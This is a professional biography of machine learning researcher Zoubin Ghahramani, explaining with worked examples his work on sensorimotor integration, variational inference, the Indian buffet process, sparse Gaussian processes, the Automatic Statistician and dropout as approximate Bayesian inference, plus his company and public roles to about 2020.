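# Zoubin Ghahramani: a professional biography, from MIT to Cambridge and Google DeepMind

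## Pennsylvania, MIT and Toronto, 1990 to 1998: from human movement to machine learning

Zoubin Ghahramani is a machine learning researcher who works on systems that represent uncertainty using probabilities. He holds a chair in Information Engineering at the University of Cambridge, and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he is a vice president of research. He came to machine learning through his doctoral research, which measured how people judge where their own hand is, and he used the same mathematics in the learning algorithms he worked on next.

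After the American School of Madrid, Ghahramani went to the University of Pennsylvania, where he took two degrees in 1990, one in cognitive science and one in computer science and engineering. That year he began a doctorate in Brain and Cognitive Sciences at MIT, and he received his PhD in 1995. The title page of his thesis, *Computation and Psychophysics of Sensorimotor Integration* (Ghahramani, 1995), lists Michael Jordan, who worked on computational models of learning and movement, as supervisor and Tomaso Poggio as co-supervisor. Ghahramani's University of Cambridge biography and MIT's library record of the thesis name only Jordan. The acknowledgements may explain why they omit Poggio, since Ghahramani thanks him there only as a member of the thesis committee. He credits his training to Jordan, without whom he says the thesis would have had no "computation", and to the neuroscientist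 Daniel Wolpert, without whom it would have had no "psychophysics" (the measurement of how perception depends on physical stimuli).

### Combining uncertain estimates

Sensorimotor integration combines information from several senses, and from the body's own motor commands, into one estimate that can guide a movement. Suppose a woman has moved her hand in the dark. She expects it to be 10 cm from where it started, with a variance of 4 cm², based on the command she sent to her muscles. She also estimates the distance from the feeling in her muscles and joints, which gives 12 cm with a variance of 1 cm². Where should she think her hand is?

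The true position is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that she never observes and must infer from the data. Her expectation before she attends to the feeling in her arm is the prior, and what she believes afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(position | reading) = P(reading | position) × P(position) / P(reading)

The first term on the right is the probability of getting that reading if the hand were at the position in question, and the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. If both sources of error follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve and are independent of each other, the posterior is Gaussian too, and the arithmetic is short. Each estimate counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which is 1/4 for the prior and 1 for the reading, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

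mean = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 cm

variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1) = 0.8 cm²

The combined variance is lower than that of either source, so even the poor estimate helped. With a variance of 0.8, the hand should lie between about 9.8 and 13.4 cm with 95% probability. Bayes' rule does not guarantee calibration, which is the match between such stated confidence and how often one is right. If the variance of the feeling in her arm were really 4 and she took it to be 1, she would reach the same answer with the same confidence, but intervals of that width would contain the hand's position only about seven times in ten.

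In the thesis Ghahramani derives this weighting from maximum likelihood, which means finding the position that would make the measurements most probable, and he treats the previous estimate as one more measurement. For Gaussian errors the answer is the same. He also describes two rival rules the brain might follow. It might use the most reliable source and ignore the rest, which in the example gives 12 cm with a variance of 1. Or it might pick one source at random each time, favouring the more reliable one, which gives 11.6 cm on average but with a variance of at least 1.6 and responses that fall into two clusters. The rules therefore lead to different responses, which can be predicted from how people respond to each sense alone.

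Ghahramani tested them on people locating sights and sounds. His results suggest that people combine vision and hearing in a way that minimises the variance of their location estimates. When he artificially shifted visual space relative to auditory space, he could also use the variability in how people located sounds to predict how much their hearing would adapt at different places.

### Judging hand position in the dark

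The best-known experiment of the MIT years applied the same principle to movement, where the quantity to estimate keeps changing. In *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, published in *Science*, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) asked whether the nervous system contains a forward model, an internal simulation that predicts the arm's next position and velocity from its present state and the motor command. Theorists had proposed such a model on computational grounds, partly because sensory feedback arrives too late to control fast movements, but its existence was still disputed.

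Eight men took part and performed 300 trials each. Each man gripped a motorised handle that kept his hand on a straight line across the front of his body. He placed his thumb on a target and saw his arm lit for two seconds. The light went out, and he moved his hand slowly to the left or right until he heard a tone, which the experimenters timed so that the distances ranged evenly from 0 to 30 cm. The motors helped the movement on some trials, resisted it on others, and did neither on the rest. He then used his other hand to move a cursor with a trackball to where he thought his unseen thumb was, and his error was the distance between the cursor and his thumb.

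The *Science* paper and the thesis give the strength of the push as 3 newtons, but a conference version, *Forward dynamic models in human motor control* by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, gives 0.3 newtons. The smaller figure fits the simulations in *Science* better, since the total forces in the three conditions differ there by only a few tenths of a newton. The argument depends only on the direction of the push.

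The men overestimated how far they had moved. Their average error, or bias, grew to a peak of 0.9 cm for movements of about one second and then declined gradually for longer ones. The variance of their estimates rose over the first second and levelled off at about 2 cm². The bias increased when a force assisted the movement and decreased when a force resisted it, but neither force affected the variance.

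Wolpert and colleagues explained this pattern with a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing state from noisy measurements. Writing x̂ for the estimate of the hand's position and velocity, u for the force on the hand and y for the sensation from muscles and joints, the filter updates the estimate as follows:

rate of change of x̂ = (A x̂ + B u) + K (y − C x̂)

The first bracket is the forward model, where A describes how the arm moves on its own and B how it responds to force. The second bracket is the difference between the actual sensation and the one expected from the estimate. K, the Kalman gain, sets how much that difference corrects the estimate. In the example of the woman's hand, the gain is 0.8, so the corrected estimate is the predicted 10 cm plus 0.8 of the 2 cm discrepancy, or 11.6 cm.

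In the simulation, the forward model overestimates the effect of force, so the estimated position moves ahead of the hand and the error grows. Sensory correction eventually offsets this growth, so the error peaks and then declines. An assisting force makes the error accumulate faster, and a resisting force slows it. The variance levels off because the filter changes how it weights prediction and sensation. At the start the man has just seen his arm, so a prediction from that state is good and the filter relies on it heavily. Over the first second the prediction becomes less certain and the filter gives more weight to sensation, after which the weighting stays roughly constant.

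Wolpert and colleagues built the overestimation into the model, setting the effect of force at 1.4 times its true value, and chose the damping and noise settings by trial and error to get a qualitative match. They could cite separate evidence that people under-reach when they point, and they reported that the shapes of the curves were not particularly sensitive to the settings. The case for a forward model in the brain rests mostly on ruling out alternatives. An estimate from motor commands alone would show bias and variance that only increase, and an estimate from sensation alone could not reproduce the effect of the forces on the bias. This rules out two simple alternatives, but not every other scheme that might weigh prediction against sensation. In his thesis Ghahramani wrote of "strong evidence" for a forward model; the *Science* paper has "evidence" at the same point, which seems the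 better judgement. The paper also proposed testing patients who have lost sensation from their limbs or who have damage to the cerebellum, a suspected site of the forward model.

### Factorial hidden Markov models and variational inference

In 1995 Ghahramani moved to the University of Toronto as a postdoctoral fellow with Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, and stayed until he joined the new Gatsby Unit in London in 1998. His subject changed from people to algorithms, but the main difficulty was still inferring what cannot be observed. A Kalman filter makes this inference easy to compute because its latent state is a few numbers with Gaussian errors. In Toronto Ghahramani worked on models whose exact posterior would take too long to compute.

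The hidden Markov model, then a standard tool in speech recognition, describes a sequence of observations using a latent state that takes one of K values at each step. The next state depends only on the present one, and each state makes some observations more probable than others. This single variable carries all the model's information about the past, so remembering 30 bits of history takes 2³⁰ states, over a billion, whereas thirty on-off variables could hold the same information. In 1991, Hinton and Christopher Williams had posed the problem of learning with a state divided among several variables in this way. *Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (Ghahramani and Jordan, 1997), a fuller treatment of a 1995 conference paper, gave a much more efficient way to do it.

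A factorial hidden Markov model has several chains of latent states running in parallel. Each chain changes by its own rules, and all of them together produce the observation. For example, ten household appliances, each on or off, might share one electricity meter. The reading at any moment is the sum of what the running appliances draw, plus noise. Ten two-state chains have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, so an ordinary hidden Markov model would need a table of 1,048,576 transition probabilities, while the factorial version needs ten tables of four probabilities each.

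Learning is difficult despite the model's compactness. The appliances switch on and off independently, but their states are no longer independent once the meter reading is known. If the kettle accounts for the reading, for example, the heater is probably off. Computing the exact posterior therefore requires considering the combinations of states at each time step, and each added appliance doubles their number. The table gives the order of the number of operations per time step for two-state chains, based on Ghahramani and Jordan's formulas.

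| Chains | Joint states | Exact, as one ordinary model | Exact, using the separate chains | Variational, per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 320 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 20,480 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 42 million | 80 |

The last column belongs to variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too costly to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. Let Y be the observations, S the latent states, and Q(S) any probability distribution over those states. Then

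log P(Y) ≥ Σ Q(S) log ( P(S, Y) / Q(S) )

where the sum runs over all settings of S. The left side is the log likelihood, which measures how well the model accounts for the data. The right side is a lower bound on it, and the gap between the two is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the true posterior P(S | Y), a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Raising the bound by adjusting Q therefore brings Q closer to the posterior. If one restricts Q to a convenient family, such as distributions in which all the states are independent, the adjustment takes a few cheap passes; Ghahramani and Jordan found that about 2 to 10 were enough. Learning then alternates between improving Q with the model's parameters fixed and improving the parameters with Q fixed, and neither step can lower the bound.

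The approximation can be poorly calibrated even when the model is correct. Suppose two identical lamps are each equally likely to be on or off, and a noiseless meter shows that their total power is that of one lamp. Under the true posterior, exactly one lamp is on, and it is equally likely to be either. No distribution that treats the lamps as independent can represent this. The closest one, by the measure above, assigns probability one to a particular lamp being the one that is on, which is wrong half the time. The bound then falls short of the log likelihood by log 2. In a large model, one cannot simply check the size of this gap, because it depends on the posterior that was too difficult to compute.

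Ghahramani and Jordan also offered a less drastic approximation, which keeps the dependence of each chain on its own past and drops only the dependence between chains. It would not help in the example of the two lamps, but it preserves more of the original model with little extra computation. On synthetic problems small enough to run the exact method, neither approximation did significantly worse than it. The version that kept the chains intact did better than the exact method on one of the four problem sizes, which they thought might be a fluke or might mean that the restriction reduced overfitting. The ordinary hidden Markov model overfitted badly. With 243 states, its test score was about 175 bits per observation worse than that of the model that generated the data, compared with 4 to 5 bits for the factorial models. However, the data came from a factorial model, which favoured the method.

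The trial on real data used 66 melodies from Bach's chorales, 30 for training and 36 for testing. The best ordinary model had 30 states, and those with more than 40 overfitted. Factorial models with up to 1,000 joint states showed no sign of overfitting, and the best of them gave the test melodies a likelihood about ten times higher. Ghahramani and Jordan conceded that a musicologist would learn little from either kind of model. They also had to treat every attribute of a note as a real number, even the yes-or-no one of whether it fell under a pause mark. *Factorial Hidden Markov Models and the Generalized Backfitting Algorithm* later criticized the learning algorithm for this restriction to real-valued data and for being hard to understand and implement.

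Variational inference predated Ghahramani's work on it. Physicists had long used the fully independent version under the name of mean field theory, and Jordan, Tommi Jaakkola and Lawrence Saul had already applied the lower bound to learning problems when the journal paper appeared. Ghahramani and these three then set out the general method in a tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Methods for Graphical Models* (Jordan, Ghahramani and colleagues, 1999). Graphical models are probability models drawn as networks, with variables as nodes and direct dependencies as links. The tutorial treats factorial hidden Markov models as one case among many. Another is a medical network of about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms. A symptom that is present links all the diseases that might have caused it, and in standard diagnostic cases the largest group of variables that an exact method must handle jointly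 had a median size of about 150. The computation grows exponentially with the size of this group, so exact diagnosis is generally infeasible.

An approximation may be good in such networks because of averaging. Where a variable has very many neighbours, the state of any one of them may matter little. Jordan and colleagues wrote that choosing an approximation involved "as much 'art' as there is 'science'", and they could give no assurance that what worked in their examples would work elsewhere. The fully independent version was known to fail in some sparse networks, where there is little to average over, and in networks whose constraints cannot all hold at once. It also gives a poor description of a posterior with several separate peaks, which is the same problem as in the two-lamps example, on a larger scale.

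Some of the Toronto work needed no approximation. In *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) considered data with many measurements per item, such as images of handwritten digits. Factor analysis explains the correlations among the measurements by a small number of latent factors, plus independent noise in each measurement. A mixture of factor analysers divides the data into clusters and gives each cluster its own factors, so it both groups and compresses the items. For ten clusters of 64-pixel images with five factors each, the model uses 3,264 numbers to describe how pixels vary together, compared with 20,800 for ten unrestricted Gaussians. The posterior over the latent variables, which are the factors and each item's cluster, can be computed exactly because everything is Gaussian given the cluster and there are only ten clusters to sum over.

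That posterior also includes a measure of uncertainty about the factors, which principal components analysis, the more common method of compression, does not provide. But Ghahramani and Hinton left the user to choose the number of clusters and factors. They suggested either testing several values on held-out data or using a full Bayesian treatment that averages over the possibilities. At the Gatsby Unit, Ghahramani and Matthew Beal took the Bayesian approach in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, using a variational approximation to infer both numbers from the data.

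## London and Cambridge, 1998 to 2015: models that measure their own uncertainty

Ghahramani was a founding faculty member of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he worked from 1998 to 2005. He was also an Associate Research Professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, from 2002 to 2012 according to his University of Cambridge biography. Wikipedia gives 2003 as the starting year, but his home page lists a course at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2002, so the earlier year is probably right. He says on a University of Cambridge page that he moved there in 2006, which is the best evidence for when his chair in Information Engineering began.

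The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2015, citing his work on variational inference, on Bayesian nonparametric models such as the "infinite latent feature model", and on sparse Gaussian processes (*Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS*). It also counts him among the pioneers of semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to a few labelled ones, and of active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which examples a person should label.

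### The Indian buffet process

Ghahramani and Beal had inferred the number of clusters in a mixture from the data. Bayesian nonparametric models go further by setting no limit on the number of parts, so the number can grow as data arrive. In *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2002), Beal, Ghahramani and Carl Rasmussen gave the hidden Markov model an unlimited number of states. They averaged over the infinitely many transition probabilities, which left only three numbers to learn.

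In a mixture model, each object belongs to exactly one cluster. This is often wrong, since a person may belong to a family, a workplace and a choir at once. Ghahramani and the psychologist Thomas Griffiths therefore wanted a prior that let each object have several latent features and set no limit on the total number of features. Researchers usually tried several numbers of features and kept the one that performed best. Griffiths and Ghahramani pointed out in *The Indian Buffet Process* (2011) that this assumes a single finite number is correct. In *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (2006), Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich gave the example of patients' symptoms, whose hidden causes may include known diseases, any number of genetic and environmental factors, and diseases that nobody has yet identified.

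Their prior is a distribution over tables of zeros and ones, with a row for each object and a column for each feature. They compared it to the lunchtime buffets of London's Indian restaurants, where the supply of dishes seems infinite. Customers stand for objects and dishes for features.

1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean a.
2. Customer n goes along the dishes that earlier customers have tried and takes each one with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it.
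3. Customer n then tries some new dishes, a Poisson number with mean a/n.

Let a be 2, and suppose the first customer takes two dishes. The second customer takes each of these with probability 1/2 and tries one new dish on average. The third takes a dish that both predecessors chose with probability 2/3, takes a dish that only one of them chose with probability 1/3, and tries 2/3 of a new dish on average. Everyone averages two dishes, but new ones become rarer as the queue moves on. The expected number of different dishes after N customers is

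a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

which comes to 5.9 for ten customers, 10.4 for a hundred and 15.0 for a thousand.

The number of features need not be fixed because Ghahramani and his co-authors derived the process from an ordinary table of K columns by letting K go to infinity, making each feature rarer as they added more. The average number of features per object then stays below the parameter a, however large K becomes. Almost all the columns are empty, and a computer has to store only those that contain a one.

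To infer the features from data, they used Gibbs sampling, which draws repeated samples from the posterior by revising one entry of the table at a time. If the order of the dishes is ignored, the order of the customers doesn't affect the probabilities, so the algorithm can treat any object as the last to arrive. To decide whether an object has a feature, it combines the share of other objects that have the feature with how well the data would fit if this object had it too. It also occasionally proposes a new feature. In a demonstration with 100 noisy images of 6 × 6 pixels, each made by adding together some of four shapes, the sampler started with one feature and stabilized after about 100 rounds. The four most common features it found matched the four shapes. Because the images came from the kind of additive model that the sampler assumed, the demonstration checked that the method works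 but was not a demanding test. In a more practical application, Wei Chu and colleagues studied groups of interacting proteins in yeast. A mixture model is wrong for this problem because one protein can belong to several groups.

The single number a controls both how many features each object has and how many exist in total. Ghahramani and colleagues considered this a defect and added a second parameter. With ten customers who average two dishes each, setting the new parameter to 0.2 or 5 gives an expected total of 3.0 or 11.7 dishes. In both versions, the total keeps growing as customers are added. Because such priors can generate many unnecessary features when the true number is finite, *The convergent Indian buffet process* (2022) proposes a process in which the number levels off. The growth is slow, and a few spurious features may do little harm to predictions. But they may still mislead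 a biologist who wants to interpret each feature, so the objection seems right for that kind of use.

### Gaussian processes and pseudo-inputs

A Gaussian process applies the same nonparametric idea to functions. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A kernel that decreases with the distance between inputs encodes the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs.

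Take the response of an organism to a drug, and suppose that before any measurement the response at each dose has mean 0 and variance 1. Let the kernel be exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between two doses in milligrams. An experimenter measures a response of 2 at 5 mg, with a noise variance of 0.25. At that dose the posterior mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.2, which is the weighted average from the example of the woman's hand, again with a weight of 0.8 on the measurement. At 6 mg the mean is 0.97 and the variance 0.71. At 8 mg the measurement has almost no influence, and the prediction is back to a mean near 0 and a variance near 1. With many measurements y, the formulas are

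mean at x = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance at x = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where K holds the covariances between all pairs of measured inputs, k those between x and each measured input, and σ² is the noise variance.

The inverse is difficult to compute for large datasets because it takes on the order of n³ operations for n data points, or 10¹² for 10,000 points. Earlier shortcuts used only a subset of the data. In 2005 Edward Snelson and Ghahramani dropped that restriction, as *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) recounts, and summarised the data by a small number m of pseudo-inputs, which can lie anywhere among the inputs. The approximation treats the data points as independent given the function's values at the pseudo-inputs. It then needs only an m × m inverse, and its slowest step takes about n × m² operations. For 100 pseudo-inputs and 10,000 points, that is 10⁸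 operations, 10,000 times fewer than the full inverse takes.

Snelson and Ghahramani chose the positions of the pseudo-inputs by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over the unknown function. The result depends on these positions. *Sparse Additive Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) criticises selecting them once and holding them fixed, and draws them from a prior instead. If the function varies more finely than the spacing of a hundred pseudo-inputs, the approximation has to count much of that variation as noise.

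### The Automatic Statistician

The accuracy of a Gaussian process's error bars depends on its kernel. If the real function is jagged, a kernel for smooth functions will give bars that are too narrow between measurements. Choosing a kernel takes expertise that most scientists with data do not have, so Ghahramani's group tried to automate the choice in a system called the Automatic Statistician. He received a $750,000 award from Google for it in 2013.

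The system builds complicated kernels by adding or multiplying simple ones, which include kernels for smooth, linear and periodic functions. The sum of the linear and periodic kernels describes a seasonal cycle on top of a trend, and their product describes a cycle whose swings grow over time. *Learning Compositional Sparse Gaussian Processes with a Shrinkage Prior* (2020) describes the search as greedy. The system fits every candidate, keeps the best one, extends it in every way the grammar allows, and repeats. A greedy search is fast but can miss a good combination if its parts fit poorly on their own.

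A longer kernel can always fit the data more closely, so the search must guard against overfitting. Ghahramani's main criterion was again the marginal likelihood. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, leaving less for any one of them. An extra component therefore raises the marginal likelihood only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh this loss.

Finally, the system expands the kernel into a sum of products and turns each product into an English phrase. In *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) reported then state-of-the-art extrapolation performance, averaged over 13 real time series. The prototype produced reports of 5 to 15 pages. One of them, on a series named "sulphuric", divided the data into nine components, including "an approximately periodic function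 with a period of 1.0 years" and several that applied only between certain dates, such as 1964 to 1990. The first four components explained 90.5% of the variation. The report also included warnings that components after the sixth might be noise or artefacts of the search, and that the system's checks had found significant discrepancies between the data and the first component. The phrases describe only the shape of a curve and don't explain what happened in 1964.

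### Dropout as approximate inference

By 2015 neural networks were setting records in speech and image recognition, but they lacked a reliable measure of their uncertainty. An image classifier gives a probability for each class, but the highest can be close to 1 even for an input unlike anything in the training data. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a posterior distribution over the weights. Computing that posterior exactly is infeasible, and the variational methods then used to approximate it doubled the number of parameters.

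Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a way to get error bars from networks that people had already trained. The paper appeared at a conference in 2016. Dropout was a common safeguard against overfitting, which switches off a random selection of units at each step of training. Practitioners normally turned it off when the network made predictions. Yarin Gal, then at Cambridge, and Ghahramani left it on. They ran the same input through the network T times, with different units missing each time, and used

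prediction = average of the T outputs

variance = sample variance of the T outputs + 1/τ

where 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. If five runs give 9, 11, 10, 14 and 6 and the noise variance is 1, the prediction is 10 and the variance is 6.8 + 1 = 7.8.

Switching units off at random amounts to drawing the weights from a distribution in which whole columns of a weight matrix are sometimes zero. Gal and Ghahramani used variational inference to argue that ordinary dropout training in effect brings this distribution as close as it can to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each feeds the next. Mathematicians already knew that a network with infinitely many hidden units is equivalent to a Gaussian process under fairly general conditions, but this argument applied to the finite networks that engineers used.

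They compared the method with two specialised ones, an earlier variational method and probabilistic backpropagation. The tests used ten regression data sets and networks with only 50 hidden units. The table gives four of the comparisons with probabilistic backpropagation, the stronger of the two. Error is the root-mean-square error, and lower is better. The log likelihood also measures how good the error bars are, and higher is better.

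| Data set | Examples | Error, rival | Error, dropout | Log likelihood, rival | Log likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Song release year | 515,345 | 8.879 | 8.849 | −3.603 | −3.588 |

Dropout had the better log likelihood on all ten data sets. Gal and Ghahramani wrote that it "significantly outperforms" the other methods in every comparison except the error on the yacht data. That claim is too strong, because the difference in error on Boston housing is 0.04, with standard errors of almost 0.2, and on two other data sets the errors are equal to the two decimals given. In a note of October 2016, they reported considerable further gains from training ten times longer. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018),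 in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines*, later found that researchers using this benchmark had often compared fully trained models with baselines, including dropout, whose training had stopped after a fixed number of steps.

In another experiment they rotated an image of the digit 1 in stages and passed each of 12 versions through an image classifier 100 times. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, a single pass could give a high probability of a 5, but that probability varied between passes over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a sensible system would have referred them to a person. When networks extrapolated carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the uncertainty kept growing away from the data with one common type of unit and levelled off with another.

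The last experiment put a simulated agent in a two-dimensional world of rewards and penalties. The agent chose each action from a single random pass through the network, so it explored more where the network was uncertain. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. The first agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still sampling random moves.

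This foreshadowed the main objection to the method. A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, and nothing in standard dropout makes that happen. For example, if a network with a single weight and a dropout probability of 10% is trained on measurements that average 1, training sets the weight to 1. Nine passes in ten then give 1 and the rest give 0, a standard deviation of 0.3 whether there are ten measurements or ten thousand. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there is little prior information, the correct posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.32 after ten measurements and 0.01 after ten thousand. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved more generally that, with a fixed dropout rate and regularisation, repeating the whole data set any number of times leaves the spread unchanged. They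 called their lemma "somewhat contrived", and real data are not exact copies, but the spread also stays the same in the single-weight example, which involves no copying.

Gal, Hron and Kendall had already replied to an earlier form of the objection in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). They accepted that the dropout probability has to fall towards zero as data accumulate, and showed how to learn it during training. Their objective balances the fit to the data against a penalty that pulls the probability towards 0.5, and the penalty's influence shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of data points. On simulated data from a straight line with noise, the network's uncertainty about the function fell as the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, and the learned probabilities fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. This answers the objection that the spread cannot shrink, but does not establish that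 it shrinks at the right rate. Osband and colleagues noted that the new method comes with no guarantee about how fast it converges or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

Ghahramani helped to find a fault in the theory. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) observed that dropout gives a weight a positive probability of being exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian prior gives it zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions is undefined, so training cannot literally be minimising it. They proposed a substitute measure and showed that the original paper's workarounds were special cases of it. The method remained in use as a first estimate that takes little computation. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, still teaches it, with the warning that it can fail far from the training data and that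 the random masks do not cover the possible weights well enough to represent the posterior.

### The case for probability in AI

The dropout paper went online in June 2015, about a week after *Nature* published Ghahramani's general argument for this kind of work. *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Ghahramani, 2015) argued that much of learning and intelligence depends on carefully representing uncertainty as probabilities.

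He offered two arguments that a rational system's degrees of belief must be probabilities. The first derives the rules of probability from the Cox axioms, a short list of conditions on sensible degrees of belief. The second, the Dutch book argument, treats a belief as a willingness to bet. Suppose a system is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for one worth £1 if it stays dry. If it buys both, it spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

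These arguments establish consistency, which is not enough to support Ghahramani's thesis, since a consistent system can still be poorly calibrated. They also don't account for the amount of computation required, and he acknowledged that the sums and integrals of Bayesian learning are generally too hard to do exactly. The guarantees of the exact calculation do not carry over to an approximation such as dropout.

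His better argument, at least for an engineer, is that decisions often depend on how uncertain you are. He gave the example of a rare disease with a prior probability of about 1 in 90,000. A symptom alone raises the probability to 0.09%, and a genetic marker alone raises it to 0.08%. Together they raise it to 6%. The patient is still most likely healthy, but a system that reported only that would give a doctor no reason to order another test.

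Ghahramani gave two reasons why uncertainty still matters with large data sets, even though the posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters normally shrinks to a point as data accumulate. First, a nonparametric model has no fixed number of parameters and can keep learning. Second, many large data sets are collections of small ones. A hospital may have a million patients but only a few measurements of each, so predictions for any one patient remain uncertain. The second reason is more persuasive because it applies even to people who do not use nonparametric models.

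Ghahramani conceded that deep networks had recently advanced speech recognition, image classification and the prediction of words in text without explicitly representing uncertainty about their parameters. He excluded such problems, where data are plentiful, from the article's focus, and wrote that probabilistic methods matter where uncertainty "plays a central role". This thesis is hard to refute, because whenever a problem is solved without probabilistic methods, one can say that uncertainty was not central to it. One of the problems he excluded, predicting words in text, became the basis of the large language models of the following decade.

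## Geometric Intelligence, Uber and public institutions, 2014 to 2020

Ghahramani's *Nature* review set aside problems where data are plentiful, and by then he had already helped to found a company that worked on problems where data are scarce. According to Yuan (2020), he started Geometric Intelligence in 2014 with Gary Marcus, Doug Bemis and Kenneth Stanley. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was chief executive. Stanley was a computer scientist who developed neural networks by a process modelled on evolution. He remembered the founding year as 2015 when Baker interviewed him for *Uber’s AI Ambition*, but 2014 fits better with Marinova's *Uber Just Bought a Startup You’ve Never Heard Of* (2016), which described the company as two years old in December 2016. Ghahramani stayed in Cambridge and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber buys Geometric Intelligence to expand its push into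 AI* (2016), served as chief science officer.

### Learning from few examples

Marcus objected that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, needs thousands of examples to learn what a child can pick up from a few. In MIT Technology Review's *Can This Man Make AI More Human?* (2015), he told a story about his two-year-old son, who saw the number 11 on a sign and asked if it was "onety-one". The boy had worked out a rule from names he knew, like "thirty-three" and "seventy-seven", and applied it to a number he could not name. Marcus wanted machines to generalise in this way. He hinted that the company was combining several techniques to achieve this, some of them compatible with deep learning.

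The story also illustrates the risk. The boy's rule was wrong for 11, and a learner with few examples has little chance of finding out where a rule fails. It should therefore hold the rule with some doubt, and Ghahramani's methods were a way of expressing that doubt. The magazine explained them using flightless birds. A system that knows only that an ostrich is a bird should expect it to fly. Suppose that 98% of birds fly, and that one flying bird in a million weighs more than 200 pounds, compared with one flightless bird in fifty. When the system learns that the ostrich weighs that much, Bayes' rule gives

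P(flies | heavy) = (0.98 × 0.000001) / (0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 0.002

A single fact has lowered the probability from 98% to 0.2%. The system can learn this much from one fact only because it already has the figures for birds in general, which somebody has to supply or the system has to learn from other data.

Ghahramani said he and Marcus had robots in mind, because in robotics "having experiences is expensive". For example, nobody can teach a car to drive by giving it a million examples of having accidents.

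The company made almost no evidence public, so outsiders had only the founders' word that its algorithms worked. Marcus said that his team had tested them on tasks at which deep learning excels, and that they had done significantly better in several cases. The profile doesn't name these tasks or give any scores. Marcus would not describe the company's products, for fear that a competitor such as Google would learn from them. A year later Marinova wrote that the company had reportedly never published research or offered a product. The aim was reasonable, though, and Engel noted in *Uber Buys New York’s Geometric Intelligence to Power New A.I. Lab* that researchers at MIT, New York University and Toronto had explored similar ideas.

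### Public roles and the argument about trust

Ghahramani also worked for several public institutions in these years. The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national centre for research in data science and AI, and his University of Cambridge biography calls him its founding Cambridge Director. C2D3's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*, a page from a Cambridge research centre, gives his title as "Cambridge Liaison Director". The second title suggests that he was the link between the university and the institute, but neither biography describes his work there. He also contributed to a 2017 policy report on machine learning from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. Summaries of his career mention the report but do not specify what he contributed.

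Ghahramani was deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in October 2016 with £10 million to study what AI might mean for human civilisation. The centre brought together researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Their topics included the regulation of autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on democracy. Ghahramani said it was important to understand how new technologies could help people rather than replace them.

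One of the centre's projects was on trust and transparency, and he set out his view of the subject in *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge article from the time of the launch. It opens with the death in May 2016 of Joshua Brown, who was using Autopilot in his Tesla. It seems that neither he nor the system detected a white-sided truck against a bright sky. Tesla said that this was the first known death in over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot, whereas there is one death every 94 million miles on American roads. This is too little data to conclude that Autopilot is safer than average. If it were exactly as dangerous as average, one would expect 1.4 deaths in 130 million miles, and there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no more than one.

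Ghahramani argued that a learning system should show how far the data have reduced its uncertainty. He said of machines that make decisions, "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us". In medicine, a system might give a badly wrong diagnosis because it has learned from too few patients, and a doctor would need to know that. In finance, a bank might hold reserves against an estimated market swing of 2%, and would want to know if 5% was also plausible.

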